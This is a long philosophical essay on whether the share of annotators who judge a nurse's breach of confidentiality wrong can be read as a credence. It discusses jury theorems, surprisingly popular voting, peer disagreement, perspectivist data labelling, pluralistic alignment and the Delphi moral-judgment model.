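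The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that allows for this. Majorities still become more reliable as the group grows, but only up to a limit. For instance, if the shared circumstances lead people towards the right answer in 80 percent of cases and towards the wrong one in the rest, the majority of even an enormous group will be right only 80 percent of the time.

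An AI model trained on a public's writing can also count the same opinions twice. Suppose a model is trained on ten people's opinions about the nurse and correctly arrives at a credence of 0.84 from their 7–3 split. If it is then given the same ten people's votes and applies the formula again, its credence rises to 0.96, although the votes add no new evidence. The formula works only if the prior odds rest on evidence other than the votes. The overlap between the training data and a poll will usually be partial, since a poll can include people whose writing was not in the data, but its size is hard to estimate.

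### What would make an answer right

The theorem applies only if there is a right answer that does not depend on the vote. Philosophers who use it to defend democracy face a dilemma about what that answer could be.

If moral realism is correct, the basic moral truths are the same everywhere, so large publics of competent and independent voters should nearly always reach the same verdict on the same question. But democracies have made opposite decisions about same-sex marriage, euthanasia and drugs. Local circumstances, such as how much a country can afford to spend on welfare, may justify some differences in policy, but they seem less likely to make euthanasia right in one country and wrong in a similar one. So some majorities are probably mistaken, and at least one of the theorem's conditions must often fail.

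This is a good argument against treating every large majority as nearly infallible, but it does not show that majorities are no better than chance. If each country's majority were right 90 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, two countries would disagree on 18 percent of questions (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). They would also disagree on 18 percent if each majority were right only 10 percent of the time. So we can't tell from the rate of disagreement alone whether majorities are usually right or usually wrong. Goodin and Estlund found the same kind of ambiguity within a single vote.

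On other views, a community's conventions determine what is right for its members. Voters' competence is then easier to establish, because people usually know the norms they live under. But the theorem also requires that voters try to report those norms. Legislators may instead vote according to conscience, party loyalty or the national interest.

The objection is weaker for annotators, who have no party to follow. Still, an annotator may know that her community's norms about secrecy condemn the nurse and answer "not wrong" because she thinks those norms are mistaken. Researchers could avoid this by asking annotators what the accepted norms are. Each answer would then be evidence about a social fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a jury theorem can apply to socially constructed moral facts, provided that they were in place before the vote. If the answers were independent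 and each had a 60% chance of being correct, a 70–30 split would make it nearly certain what the norm was.

The crude version of relativism holds that an act is wrong for a society exactly when most of its members say so. On that view, the votes are simply an opinion poll, and anyone who disagrees with the majority is mistaken, including an abolitionist in a slaveholding society.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

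Prelec and colleagues propose asking each respondent to answer a question and to predict how other people will answer it. Their method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the respondents predicted on average. It does not require anyone to estimate the respondents' competence.

Most people in their study answered "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who answered "no" probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. The average predicted share of "yes" answers was therefore higher than the actual share, so the method correctly selected "no".

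The method depends on a comparison between two possible worlds. Suppose 90 percent of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent say "yes" given that it isn't. Respondents who know these rates, but not which world they are in, will predict a "yes" share between 60 and 90 percent. The actual share of 60 percent is lower than they predicted, which points to "no". The same comparison explained why a 70–30 vote from annotators who condemn readily could favour the nurse, except that here the respondents' own predictions replace the expected shares.

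A vote split alone cannot show which answer is right, and asking people how confident they are does not fix the problem. Prelec and colleagues prove this by constructing two questions with identical results. On both, two thirds of people say "yes" with a confidence of 2/3, and the rest say "no" with a confidence of 5/6. Yet the right answer is "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. On the first, about 95 percent would have said "yes" if "yes" were right, so two thirds is low. On the second, only 17 percent would have said "yes" if "yes" were wrong, so two thirds is high.

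The method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting on 490 items about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to questions whose correct answer is a ranking of several options.

None of the 490 items was a moral question. *Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that the method could be used on the morality of abortion, since the people running it never need to know the right answer. No trial on moral questions seems to have been published, and researchers would have no agreed answers to check the results against.

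In the nurse's case, the method would select "not wrong" if the annotators predicted on average that 80 of 100 people would say "wrong", and it would select "wrong" if they predicted 60. It would not give a credence in either case.

It is also doubtful that the reasoning carries over to ethics, because respondents need some idea of how opinion would divide if the other answer were right. People can guess how many others would recognise the name of a real state capital, but it is much less clear how an annotator could estimate how many people would condemn the nurse if she had acted rightly.

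The method can also favour fringe beliefs. A commenter on Stuart_Armstrong's LessWrong post *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?* (2017) wondered how it would handle whether homeopathy cures cancer. Suppose 10 percent of people say that it does and correctly predict that 10 percent will say so, while everyone else predicts 2 percent. The average prediction is 2.8 percent, below the actual 10 percent, so the method selects "yes". It could likewise select a small group's unusual moral view if the group's members knew how many they were and everyone else underestimated their number.

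## Whether others' disagreement should lower confidence in a moral judgment

Suppose a genetic counsellor has thought through the nurse's case and is 90 percent confident that the nurse was right to warn the sister. She then learns that 70 of 100 people say the nurse was wrong. According to conciliationism, the best-developed argument for a link between moral diversity and moral uncertainty, she should become less confident if she has good reason to think that the people who disagree are as likely to be right as she is.

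### The restaurant bill

Conciliationists usually begin with an example from arithmetic. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, describes two friends who often split restaurant bills. They usually agree on the shares, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Tonight one calculates $43 each and the other $49. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that both should become less confident in their answers.

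Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines an epistemic peer as someone you think is as likely as you to be mistaken about a claim, supposing that the two of you disagree about it. He holds that a peer's conclusion deserves the same weight as your own, and defends this with an example of two friends, who are peers, judging horse races. Suppose one of them were entitled to 70 percent confidence in her own verdict whenever they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and her friend about 30. She would conclude that she was the better judge without ever checking who won a race, which Elga calls absurd.

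Conciliationists also need a rule about what may count against a dissenter. Under David Christensen's principle of Independence, you should not rely on your own reasoning about a disputed question when judging how reliable someone else is on it. Otherwise the first diner could say that the answer is $43, so her friend must have made a mistake this time. The counsellor likewise can't dismiss the 70 by saying that they condemned an act she has shown to be right. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to the principle and defends a revised version.

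Independence does allow her to consider how the disagreement arose. In Elga's example, you know that your friend cannot think straight in hot weather. If you would have been 80 percent confident beforehand that you would be right in a hot-day disagreement, you should be 80 percent confident that you are right when one occurs. The counsellor might similarly discount annotators who spent ten seconds on the case.

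### From one peer to a hundred

Conciliationism can produce a credence of 0.7 from a 70/30 vote, but only with further assumptions. Kelly (2011) rejects the equal weight view, but illustrates it in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* with an agnostic whose credence in God is 0.5 and an atheist whose credence is 0.1. On this view, if they are peers, both should move to the average, 0.3. Suppose all 100 annotators are the counsellor's peers, and 70 are certain the nurse acted wrongly while 30 are certain she did not. Averaging their credences with the counsellor's own 0.1 gives about 0.69.

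The result depends on everyone being certain. If they are not, the same vote share of 0.7 can go with different average credences. If the 70 have a credence of 0.6 that she acted wrongly and the 30 have a credence of 0.4, the average is 0.54. If the 70 are at 0.95 and the 30 at 0.45, it is 0.80.

Elga does not think peers should always average their opinions. If 99 people you count as arithmetical peers all agree on an answer different from yours, he says, you should become extremely confident in theirs, and he cites Condorcet's reasoning about groups. By the same reasoning, 70 independent votes against 30 could leave the counsellor almost certain that the nurse acted wrongly. So of two people who both give peers equal weight, one who averages opinions could end up at 0.69, while one who treats each opinion as separate evidence could end up above 0.99.

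According to Vavova, if half of your peers agree with you and half disagree, and you know nothing else about how opinion is distributed, you should move toward agnosticism. She says that if 70 agree and 30 disagree, it may be rational to be more confident than in the even split, although the 30 may still rightly make you less confident than you were. She does not say how confident you should be, and her argument gives no reason to choose 0.7 in particular. A majority on your side can lower your confidence if you had expected a larger one, as with the annotators who condemn readily.

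The vote share also constrains confidence in a more limited way. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) imagines two careful people, Joan and John, who get different results from the same calculation. We would conclude that at least one of them had made a mistake, even if we couldn't find it. Enoch argues that anyone who accepts objective moral truths can say the same when two sensible people disagree about whether to criminalise a drug. On that assumption, at least 30 of the 100 annotators are wrong about the nurse.

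If someone knows only that people split 70/30 on a moral question, and not which side the majority took, she can be at most 70 percent confident in her own judgment, unless she has reason to think she is a better judge than the others. This limit no longer applies once she learns which side the majority took.

### Setiya's worry and Vavova's reply

Kieran Setiya, whom Vavova quotes, accepts that conciliationism is tempting but thinks it leads to "a devastating skepticism", because peers routinely disagree about ethics. He imagines a stranger who agrees with you about everything except ethics and believes, say, that people should be utterly selfish. If the stranger is your peer, under conciliationism you should become agnostic about whether he is right. Setiya thinks we should condemn such people rather than defer to them.

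Vavova replies that peer disagreement about morality is rarer than it looks, because many disputes that seem moral are about facts. Two people may disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it deters crime. Each may then have to doubt her verdict on the death penalty, but not her view of what would justify a punishment. If the annotators disagree only about whether the sister would have found out anyway, the counsellor has no new reason to doubt her view of promises.

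Enoch agrees that some moral disputes come from disagreement about facts, but he thinks it very unlikely that all of them do. For example, teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain would not make him support human rights.

Vavova's second step concerns disputes that really are moral. She asks the reader to imagine disagreeing about abortion with three people. Ann shares your other moral views and your politics. Beth disagrees with you about many other moral matters. Clarisse is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about all of them. Independence requires you to set aside whatever is in dispute before you judge how reliable each person is. That leaves a great deal of moral agreement to go on with Ann, but none with Clarisse. You therefore have no good reason to regard Clarisse as a peer, and conciliationism does not require you to become less confident because of her disagreement.

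Independence therefore both supports and limits conciliationism. It prevents you from dismissing a dissenter by assuming that you are right, but it also rules out evidence you would need to show that she is your equal.

One objection is that you should have to show that you are more reliable than Clarisse before you ignore her. Vavova answers with the example of Zelda, who disagrees with you about everything. Once you set aside everything in dispute, you have no beliefs left with which to show that you are the better judge. A rule that demanded such proof would therefore require you to doubt all of your beliefs, including those unrelated to ethics. Vavova prefers a rule that requires you to change your confidence only when you have good independent reason to think the other person is at least as likely as you to be right.

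Setiya also objects that if there is no fact about how reliable you should think Clarisse is, there may be no fact about how confident you should be after meeting her. Vavova responds that conciliationism covers one kind of evidence and leaves the rest to a general theory of rationality, which she does not supply. She admits that carrying on as before in such cases "smacks of a kind of epistemic narcissism". This seems to me the least satisfying part of her reply, because it avoids scepticism without explaining why confidence is justified.

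Some real peer disagreements remain, such as those between friends who share most of their moral views but differ over euthanasia. Vavova accepts that these friends should be agnostic, and thinks this reasonable because the evidence on such questions is murky and bias is common. A humble person would have been unsure before learning that anyone disagreed. Even Setiya concedes that some ethical questions are so controversial and hard to resolve that we should doubt our answers.

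If Vavova is right, the same 70/30 split gives less reason for doubt when it comes from two camps with deeply opposed values than when it comes from people who otherwise agree.

### Keeping the original reasons in view

Kelly (2006) argued in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, a peer's disagreement does not by itself undermine your view. His 2011 paper defends a more moderate position, the total evidence view, which holds that what you should believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and what each person concluded from it.

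In Kelly's main example, two peers have the same evidence, but one has a credence of 0.8 in a hypothesis and the other has a credence of 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. But suppose the evidence does make the hypothesis unlikely, and the peer at 0.2 recognised this while the other misjudged it. Kelly finds it implausible that both should move equally far, though he allows that the peer who judged correctly may have to become somewhat less confident.

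Kelly also describes two peers who misread the same evidence. The evidence supports a credence of only 0.3, but one peer arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If both move to the midpoint, 0.8, their new credence is reasonable according to the equal weight view. Kelly objects that rational belief should not be so easy to obtain.

So in the nurse's case, the poll can't settle what the counsellor's credence should be. If the sister's interest in knowing really does outweigh the promise, and the counsellor recognised this for good reasons, she may keep her credence well above the level that averaging would give. If she had overlooked something about confidentiality, she should have been less confident even before the poll. But she may feel equally sure in both situations, and conciliationists can reasonably say that this is exactly when other people's opinions are useful.

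Both sides, including Kelly, accept that if you know nothing relevant except how opinion is distributed, the distribution determines what you should believe, and peers' opinions should count equally. A researcher who sees a spreadsheet entry reading "70 wrong, 30 not wrong" without the story is close to this position, but once she reads the story, she also has the arguments about promises and harm to consider.

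### Whether anonymous annotators are peers

The counsellor knows very little about the annotators. Vavova considers a similar case in which she thinks an ice jam has caused a leak in her office ceiling and someone disagrees. If all she knows is that this person is human and disagrees, he could be a Californian who has never seen snow or someone from Wisconsin who knows more about ice than she does. She cannot compare his reliability with her own, so conciliationism does not determine whether she should lower her confidence.

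But this is too pessimistic about most surveys. Researchers often know which population the annotators came from and whether they passed attention checks. If the counsellor has no reason to think herself a better moral judge than the average member of that population, she has some reason to treat its members as roughly her equals. But she may have spent an hour on a case the annotators read in a minute, and retests suggest that some of them would have given a different verdict a week later.

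Ann could apply Vavova's test with a dataset that records each annotator's answers to many cases. Suppose 40 of the 100 annotators agree with her on nearly every other case, and they favour the nurse by 24 to 16. The other 60 condemn the nurse by 54 to 6. The overall vote is still 70 to 30 against the nurse, but 60 percent of the annotators who usually agree with Ann also agree with her here.

But a critic of the nurse could do the same and find a different set of peers who mostly agree with him. Elga acknowledges that the friends we count as peers on controversial issues tend to hold views like ours, and he uses this to explain why equal weight does not make us suspend judgment about everything. This tendency also means that people with opposed moral outlooks may each be reassured by the same poll.

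People respond to strangers' opinions, though most do not change much. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, 2,159 participants judged everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Some then learned what share of Reddit users disagreed with them, without seeing any arguments. In 15.9 percent of these cases, the participant changed verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3 percent in a control group that learned nothing about others' views. Judgments weakened more when a larger share of users disagreed.

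Seeing the split could also increase confidence. When people had room to become more confident in a judgment, they did so 25.9 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent in the control group. The experiment shows how people react but not how they ought to. Someone who became less confident may have treated the votes as evidence or just disliked being in the minority.

### Philosophers and the public

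If lay people are poor moral judges, the counsellor might do better to consult specialists. In *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, Singh (2020) argues that disagreement among lay people is easy to explain, because at least one side may be ignorant, biased or dogmatic. Disagreement among moral philosophers has lasted for centuries and is harder to explain if they are experts.

The evidence for moral expertise is mixed. Singh cites studies in which the order of hypothetical cases swayed philosophers' judgments much as it swayed lay people's, and in which philosophers tended to rationalise conclusions they already favoured. He still thinks philosophers are better at moral reasoning overall, because they know the main theories and objections and are practised at assessing arguments. That is plausible, but knowing the arguments about confidentiality does not guarantee a better judgment about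 the nurse.

Philosophers certainly disagree about moral theory. Singh reports a survey of 1,972 professional philosophers, published by David Bourget and David Chalmers in 2014:

| Preferred theory | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Deontology, which emphasises duties | 25.9% |
| Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results | 23.6% |
| Virtue ethics, which emphasises character | 18.2% |
| Other | 32.3% |

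These shares are weak evidence of how philosophers would vote on the nurse. Consequentialists could disagree about whether breaking such promises does more harm than good, and a deontologist might recognise a duty to warn as well as a duty to keep secrets. Vavova points out that Kant and Mill could agree that kicking puppies is wrong while explaining it differently. To compare experts with the public, researchers would have to give both groups the same case rather than rely on the survey of theories.

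Some philosophers, following Nietzsche, conclude from expert disagreement that there are no objective moral facts. Singh replies that this argument undermines itself. Philosophers also disagree about whether such facts exist, so by the same reasoning the claim that there are none could not be objectively true. He also cites the philosopher David Brink's comparison with astronomy, where experts once disagreed about whether black holes existed, but nobody concluded that there was no fact of the matter.

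Singh's arguments are about whether moral truths exist, so they leave room for doubt about what those truths are. An outsider who heard astronomers arguing about whether black holes existed had good reason to be unsure. Similarly, a moral realist can think that the nurse's act has an objective moral status and still treat a split among competent judges as a reason for caution.

### Near-unanimity and stubborn dissent

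In a slaveholding society, conciliationism could lead an early abolitionist to doubt that slavery is wrong. Suppose she regards her 99 neighbours as peers and they all approve of slavery. On Elga's view, their opinions should far outweigh hers. That would not by itself refute the view, since evidence can mislead. Vavova compares her to someone who sees a red wall, then gets strong but false evidence of trick lighting, and so should doubt that the wall is red.

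Still, the abolitionist may have good reason not to count her neighbours as peers on this question. Enoch argues that self-interest distorts moral beliefs, and notes that people's views on controversial questions tend to match their interests closely. He says it would have been surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had found it unobjectionable. An abolitionist can point out that her neighbours profit from slavery without first assuming that slavery is wrong, so she can discount their views for this reason without violating Independence. Doing so weakens the majority's opinion as evidence, but she still needs arguments to show that slavery is wrong.

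Enoch's other example is Peter Singer and Peter Unger's belief that people should give almost all their money to famine relief, which nearly everyone rejects. He says that if Singer and Unger were right, this disagreement would be easy to explain, since agreeing would mean giving up most of one's belongings or admitting to grave wrongdoing. Alice's problem in the restaurant is similar, because 98 diners who tell her to enjoy her dinner would also have an interest in believing that she may.

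Persistent dissent can also be weak evidence. Singh mentions public disagreement about evolution and vaccine safety. If 30 percent of a population rejected evolution, a biologist would not have to lower her credence in it to 0.7. Her training and her field's record of successful predictions give her reasons to trust biologists over the dissenters, and those reasons don't depend on assuming that evolution is true.

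Such grounds are harder to find in ethics because there is no agreed list of right answers. The counsellor can still check whether dissenters misunderstood the case, answered hastily or had something to gain. If the 30 or the 70 pass all these checks and share most of her moral outlook, their disagreement is a serious reason to doubt her judgment.

### An argument from disagreement in AI alignment

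Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask who should decide which norms an AI system follows. They observe that reasonable people and ethical theories disagree about which reasons matter and how much, and they call uncertainty "the rational response" to this disagreement. Because of this uncertainty, developers cannot justify a set of norms simply by showing that it is correct. Democratic approaches try to provide a political justification instead, by giving the people affected a say.

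The step from disagreement to uncertainty needs more support than they give it, and much depends on who counts as "reasonable". Conciliationism supports the step if the word covers only people we have independent grounds to regard as about as reliable as ourselves. But if anyone thoughtful and sincere counts, that may include Setiya's stranger, whose disagreement Vavova thinks gives us no reason to change our minds.

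Conciliationism is itself contested. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025) says the view has received largely negative attention since its introduction. Christensen told 3:16 AM that he was significantly less confident in it than he would be if all excellent epistemologists endorsed it, though he suspected he was still a bit more confident than the view allowed. A critic such as Kelly could accept that developers are often uncertain about ethics but deny that disagreement alone makes uncertainty rational.

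Developers may also have reasons for doubt that do not depend on disagreement. Someone writing rules for a medical assistant could be unsure how to weigh keeping a patient's secret against protecting a relative's health, even without seeing a poll. Annotators might then disagree because the same question is difficult for them too. Steingrüber and Baum themselves suggest that we are not equally uncertain about all norms, since we may be surer that coercion needs a justification than about many other things.

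Their argument for democratic input does not depend on how large the disagreement is. A developer with a credence of 0.95 that a rule is correct and one with a credence of 0.7 both lack certainty, so neither can offer a "sure theoretical justification". But the first has a much stronger reason to adopt the rule, and we could not tell which credence a developer has from the fact that 70 percent of people support the rule.

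## The argument that matching the distribution is fair representation

Condorcet's theorem and conciliationism both treat the annotators' verdicts as evidence about what the nurse did. Perspectivists in machine learning start elsewhere. They think annotators' differing labels are worth keeping, often because the labels express the views of people whom an AI system will serve. Their argument for keeping the 70/30 split runs roughly as follows:

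1. Each verdict on the nurse is a fact about the person who gave it, and the 30 belong to the public as much as the 70 do.
2. No annotator has a special claim to have her verdict treated as the official label.
3. A majority label erases the verdicts of the 30.
4. A system that speaks for a population should not erase the views of part of it.
5. So a system that speaks for this population should keep the 70/30 split.

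The 0.7 in this argument is a share of people, and no premise is about the probability that the nurse acted wrongly.

Premise 2 could mean that annotators have equal standing or that they are equally reliable. The second claim is probably false, but the argument needs only the first. Similarly, people can defend one vote per adult without believing that all adults are equally well informed.

The conclusion also applies only to systems that speak for a population, and a nurse who asks an assistant for advice may not want it to speak for the public. Even a system that does can represent a split in opinion in more than one way. If 70 percent of people think an act is wrong, a model could call it wrong in 70 percent of its answers, or it could report that percentage every time.

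### From labelling to pluralism

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues set out perspectivism as a research programme in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021; later version 2023). They object to the usual practice of collecting several labels per example and reducing them to one by majority vote. They think this presents the majority's opinion as objective advice, and they want to give a voice to people with minority views. But many of their reasons are practical. The real experts may be in the minority, disagreement can mark borderline cases, and models trained on all the labels have sometimes made better predictions.

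Basile and colleagues also recommend asking annotators how confident they are in each label, so researchers can find the hardest cases. Asking would be unnecessary if the spread of labels already measured confidence.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to language models and distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the range of ideas a public finds acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers. It would give the case for keeping the promise and the case for warning the sister. A steerable model answers from a specified viewpoint, such as that of a strict defender of confidentiality. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so it would say "wrong" 70 times in 100.

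Only distributional pluralism requires the 70/30 split. An Overton pluralistic model includes a view if enough people support it for it to count as reasonable, and 30 percent would presumably be enough. Both views would then appear in the answer, with or without the percentages.

Proponents of distributional pluralism claim less for it than critics sometimes assume. Sorensen and colleagues describe a distributionally pluralistic model as "well-calibrated" to its population, meaning that its answers agree with people's answers, not that they are correct. The uses they list are mostly in research, such as simulating populations and trying out surveys. They discuss advice under Overton pluralism, and say that random variation is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) likewise calls distributional pluralism a "descriptive approach".

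### Keeping the labels and denying a single right answer

Weak and strong perspectivism differ in what researchers do with data, but researchers don't all draw the line in the same place. For Basile and colleagues, a weak perspectivist gathers many labels and then reduces them to one, while a strong perspectivist keeps them all through training or testing. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) reserves "strong" for systems whose output also reflects several perspectives.

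*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) also distinguishes weak from strong perspectivists by their views on truth. Weak perspectivists assume that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it than others, while strong perspectivists believe that several valid answers coexist and that "correctness is group-relative".

The distinction is clearer if the weak form is the advice to keep the labels and the strong form is the claim that no single label is right. A researcher can follow the advice without accepting the claim. She might train a model on the 70/30 split because she wants it to represent the public, while believing that the minority is mistaken about the nurse.

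Low agreement among annotators is poor evidence for the strong form. Basile and colleagues cite chance-corrected agreement of 0.25 in grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 in detecting ischemia, a lack of blood supply, from recordings of brain activity. Both figures are far below 1, which would be perfect agreement, but each patient still either has ischemia or does not. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) makes the related point that labels can vary because a question is conceptually difficult.

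The strong form is more plausible when the question is how people read or react to something. *Whose Values?* (2025) argues that there is no single correct label for the values a social media post expresses, because readers interpret both the post and the values differently. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* says the distribution of labels "*is* the phenomenon of interest", but only for evaluative tasks. This is true by definition if researchers want to know what people think of the nurse, but if they want to know whether she should have warned the sister, it assumes there is nothing to find out beyond what people think.

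### Whose opinions, and in answer to what question

A system can represent a population fairly only if someone has chosen the population. Sorensen and colleagues admit it is unclear whose distribution a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should match. If patients and their relatives judge the nurse differently, there is no neutral way to decide how much weight to give each group.

Perspectivists can rightly criticise the poll in the slaveholding society for asking only free citizens and leaving out the people with the most at stake. Suppose a third of the population were enslaved, and all of them would have said that owning slaves is wrong. Including them would raise the share giving that answer from zero to one third. But one third is still far below the credence a reader today would have in that claim.

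The sample also has to be large. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, estimate that representing the spread of opinion on each example takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. They mention a study that recruited 641, but for only 15 examples. Most datasets have far fewer annotators per example. With five randomly chosen annotators, a view held by 30 percent of the population would go unrecorded about 17 percent of the time, even if the dataset kept every label.

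The split also depends on the instructions annotators receive. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, in which annotators are invited to give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they are asked to apply one view set out in guidelines. They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and having each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

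| Instructions | Average agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: whether the annotator personally feels the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive: whether the post meets the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control: the prescriptive question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

These averages are what we would see if every post split its group about 85/15 under the descriptive instructions and 97/3 under the detailed guidelines. The posts were the same, and the annotators who received the detailed guidelines had not necessarily changed their minds about hate speech. The short definition given to the control group had little effect, which suggests that people rely on their own views unless the guidelines are thorough.

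Annotators who applied a hospital's confidentiality policy to the nurse might likewise agree much more than annotators who gave their own opinions. Any remaining split would suggest that some had misread the policy or that it had gaps. Premise 1 is about people's own views, so the argument for representation covers only descriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues think both kinds of annotation are legitimate, but they also think a dataset has no clear use if its creators never chose between them.

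### Telling a perspective from a mistake

If every label counts as a perspective, careless clicks are represented along with considered views. Perspectivists recognise the problem. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* distinguishes between disagreement (visible in the labels), subjectivity (dependence on a person's perspective) and reliability (an annotator's consistency, whatever her stance). Attention checks and repeated questions can help with reliability. Basile and colleagues still list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and think researchers need to investigate when the two can be separated at all.

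A system that models each annotator to preserve their perspectives can still fail to find where they disagree. Homayounirad and colleagues tried to identify arguments on which annotators would disagree about the values involved. Their first methods predicted each annotator's labels and looked for differences between the predictions. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, these methods averaged between 0.25 and 0.36, while random guessing scored 0.51. A model trained directly to predict disagreement reached 0.80, though the comparison is not quite even because only this model used extra training examples to balance the data.

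A sincere view can also be mistaken. The free citizens who approved of slavery might have read the question carefully and given the same answer every week, so no reliability check would remove their answers. Someone who accepts only the weak form of the argument can reply that representing people includes representing their mistakes, as elections do. The strong form implies that the citizens' answer was valid, at least relative to their group, which most readers will find hard to accept.

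### Delphi and the reproduction of prejudice

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, is the best-known attempt to model people's moral verdicts. *Can machines learn morality?* (2021) describes it as trained to predict people's ethical judgments of everyday situations. For example, Delphi labels "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts how visitors to the website easily got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the site added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it made visitors accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

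Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, later gave a fuller account of Delphi. It was trained on 1.7 million judgments, mostly by educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, and matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8 percent of new examples. To test it for prejudice, the researchers combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 social identities, producing 8,094 prompts such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers denied the right in 1.3 percent of all cases, and in about 6 percent of cases where the identity was defined by social class or wealth, such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2 percent, perhaps because some of the original denials described how the world is.

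Jiang and colleagues assumed in this test that everyone has all of these rights, and they counted any denial as bias. A pure description of opinion would not need this assumption. If most annotators denied homeless people a right, a model that predicted this would be accurate. The researchers were therefore judging Delphi by a moral standard that did not come from the votes.

In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls proposed looking for moral principles in the patterns of many people's judgments. He later argued that ethics must "work from both ends", using principles of justice to correct widely shared judgments as well as drawing the principles from them. Jiang and colleagues took a step in this direction by collecting extra judgments on topics where their model Delphi had gone wrong, many of which concerned social justice. This cut the failure rate from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. Sorensen and colleagues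 similarly suggest that distribution matching could leave out answers outside a window of reasonableness.

This is a sensible reply to the worry about prejudice, but it changes the number. Suppose 10 of the 30 people who defend the nurse do so only because they despise the patient's ethnic group. If researchers drop those 10, the share who say "wrong" rises from 70 to 78 percent. The new figure depends on the researchers' moral judgment about which views to represent. Democracies do something comparable when their constitutions protect rights against majorities, so a perspectivist can accept the change. But she can no longer claim that the number reflects only what the public thinks.

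### Why a description of opinion should guide anyone

Delphi's creators called it a model of descriptive ethics, but its answers took the form "it's wrong". In its critique of Delphi, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) accepts that a representative collection of judgments could be useful for studying what people believe. But it argues that a model that generates moral judgments cannot be merely descriptive, because a moral judgment is a claim about how people ought to act.

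Talat and colleagues also reject the analogy with crowds that estimate quantities. In a contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the true weight. They say morality has no empirically verifiable answer of that kind, and the average view may just be the prejudice of the day. They point out that anti-Roma views are common in much of Europe and held by a majority in some places. Moral change also depends on dissent and debate, as the abolition of slavery did. They use the phrase "populism without democracy" for a model trained on past judgments, which is fixed at one moment and which people cannot argue with or hold to account.

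Distribution matching answers part of this criticism because it preserves the dissent that majority labels hide. In Delphi's tests, according to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), three crowdworkers rated whether each free-text answer was plausible, and the majority decided. If 70 percent of people found "it's wrong" a plausible verdict on the nurse, at least two of three raters would accept it about 78 percent of the time, and the record would not show that anyone objected.

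A model that matches the distribution would still be open to the charge of inconsistency. Talat and colleagues observe that a survey should find conflicting judgments, but that one set of moral rules cannot contain them all. A model that answers the same question "wrong" 70 times and "not wrong" 30 times contradicts itself if each answer is its advice, but not if each answer represents a different member of the public. Users would need to know which kind of answer they were getting.

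A clearer remedy is to have the model report people's moral judgments instead of making its own. "She acted wrongly" is a moral judgment, while "about 70 percent of this population would say she acted wrongly" is a description that researchers can check with a poll. The objection that predictions become prescriptions applies fully to the judgment, but applies to the description only if people treat it as advice. The description gives the nurse a reason to act one way or the other only if she also believes that the majority is probably right, or that she owes something to public opinion even when it is wrong.

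### Disagreement as a source of knowledge

The argument so far has treated representing people and finding out what is right as separate tasks. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that this separation is often a mistake. They challenge the common assumption that disagreement matters only for subjective tasks, and only on ethical or political grounds. They use the term "perspectival homogenization" for suppressing relevant disagreement without good reason, and argue that developers who do this may also lose knowledge.

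They give several reasons. People with different backgrounds know different things and are less likely to make the same errors. Members of marginalised groups who have worked together to understand their situation may recognise harms that others miss. People who expect disagreement have to give reasons, and they examine the other side's reasons more closely. Disagreement is also higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning or information is. Learning that annotators disagreed a lot about certain posts should, other things being equal, lower our confidence in a classifier trained on those labels.

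This reasoning is close to conciliationism, and it does not support reading 0.7 as a credence either. The disagreement is a reason to trust the classifier less, but Fazelpour and Fleisher don't claim that the vote share measures how much less to trust it.

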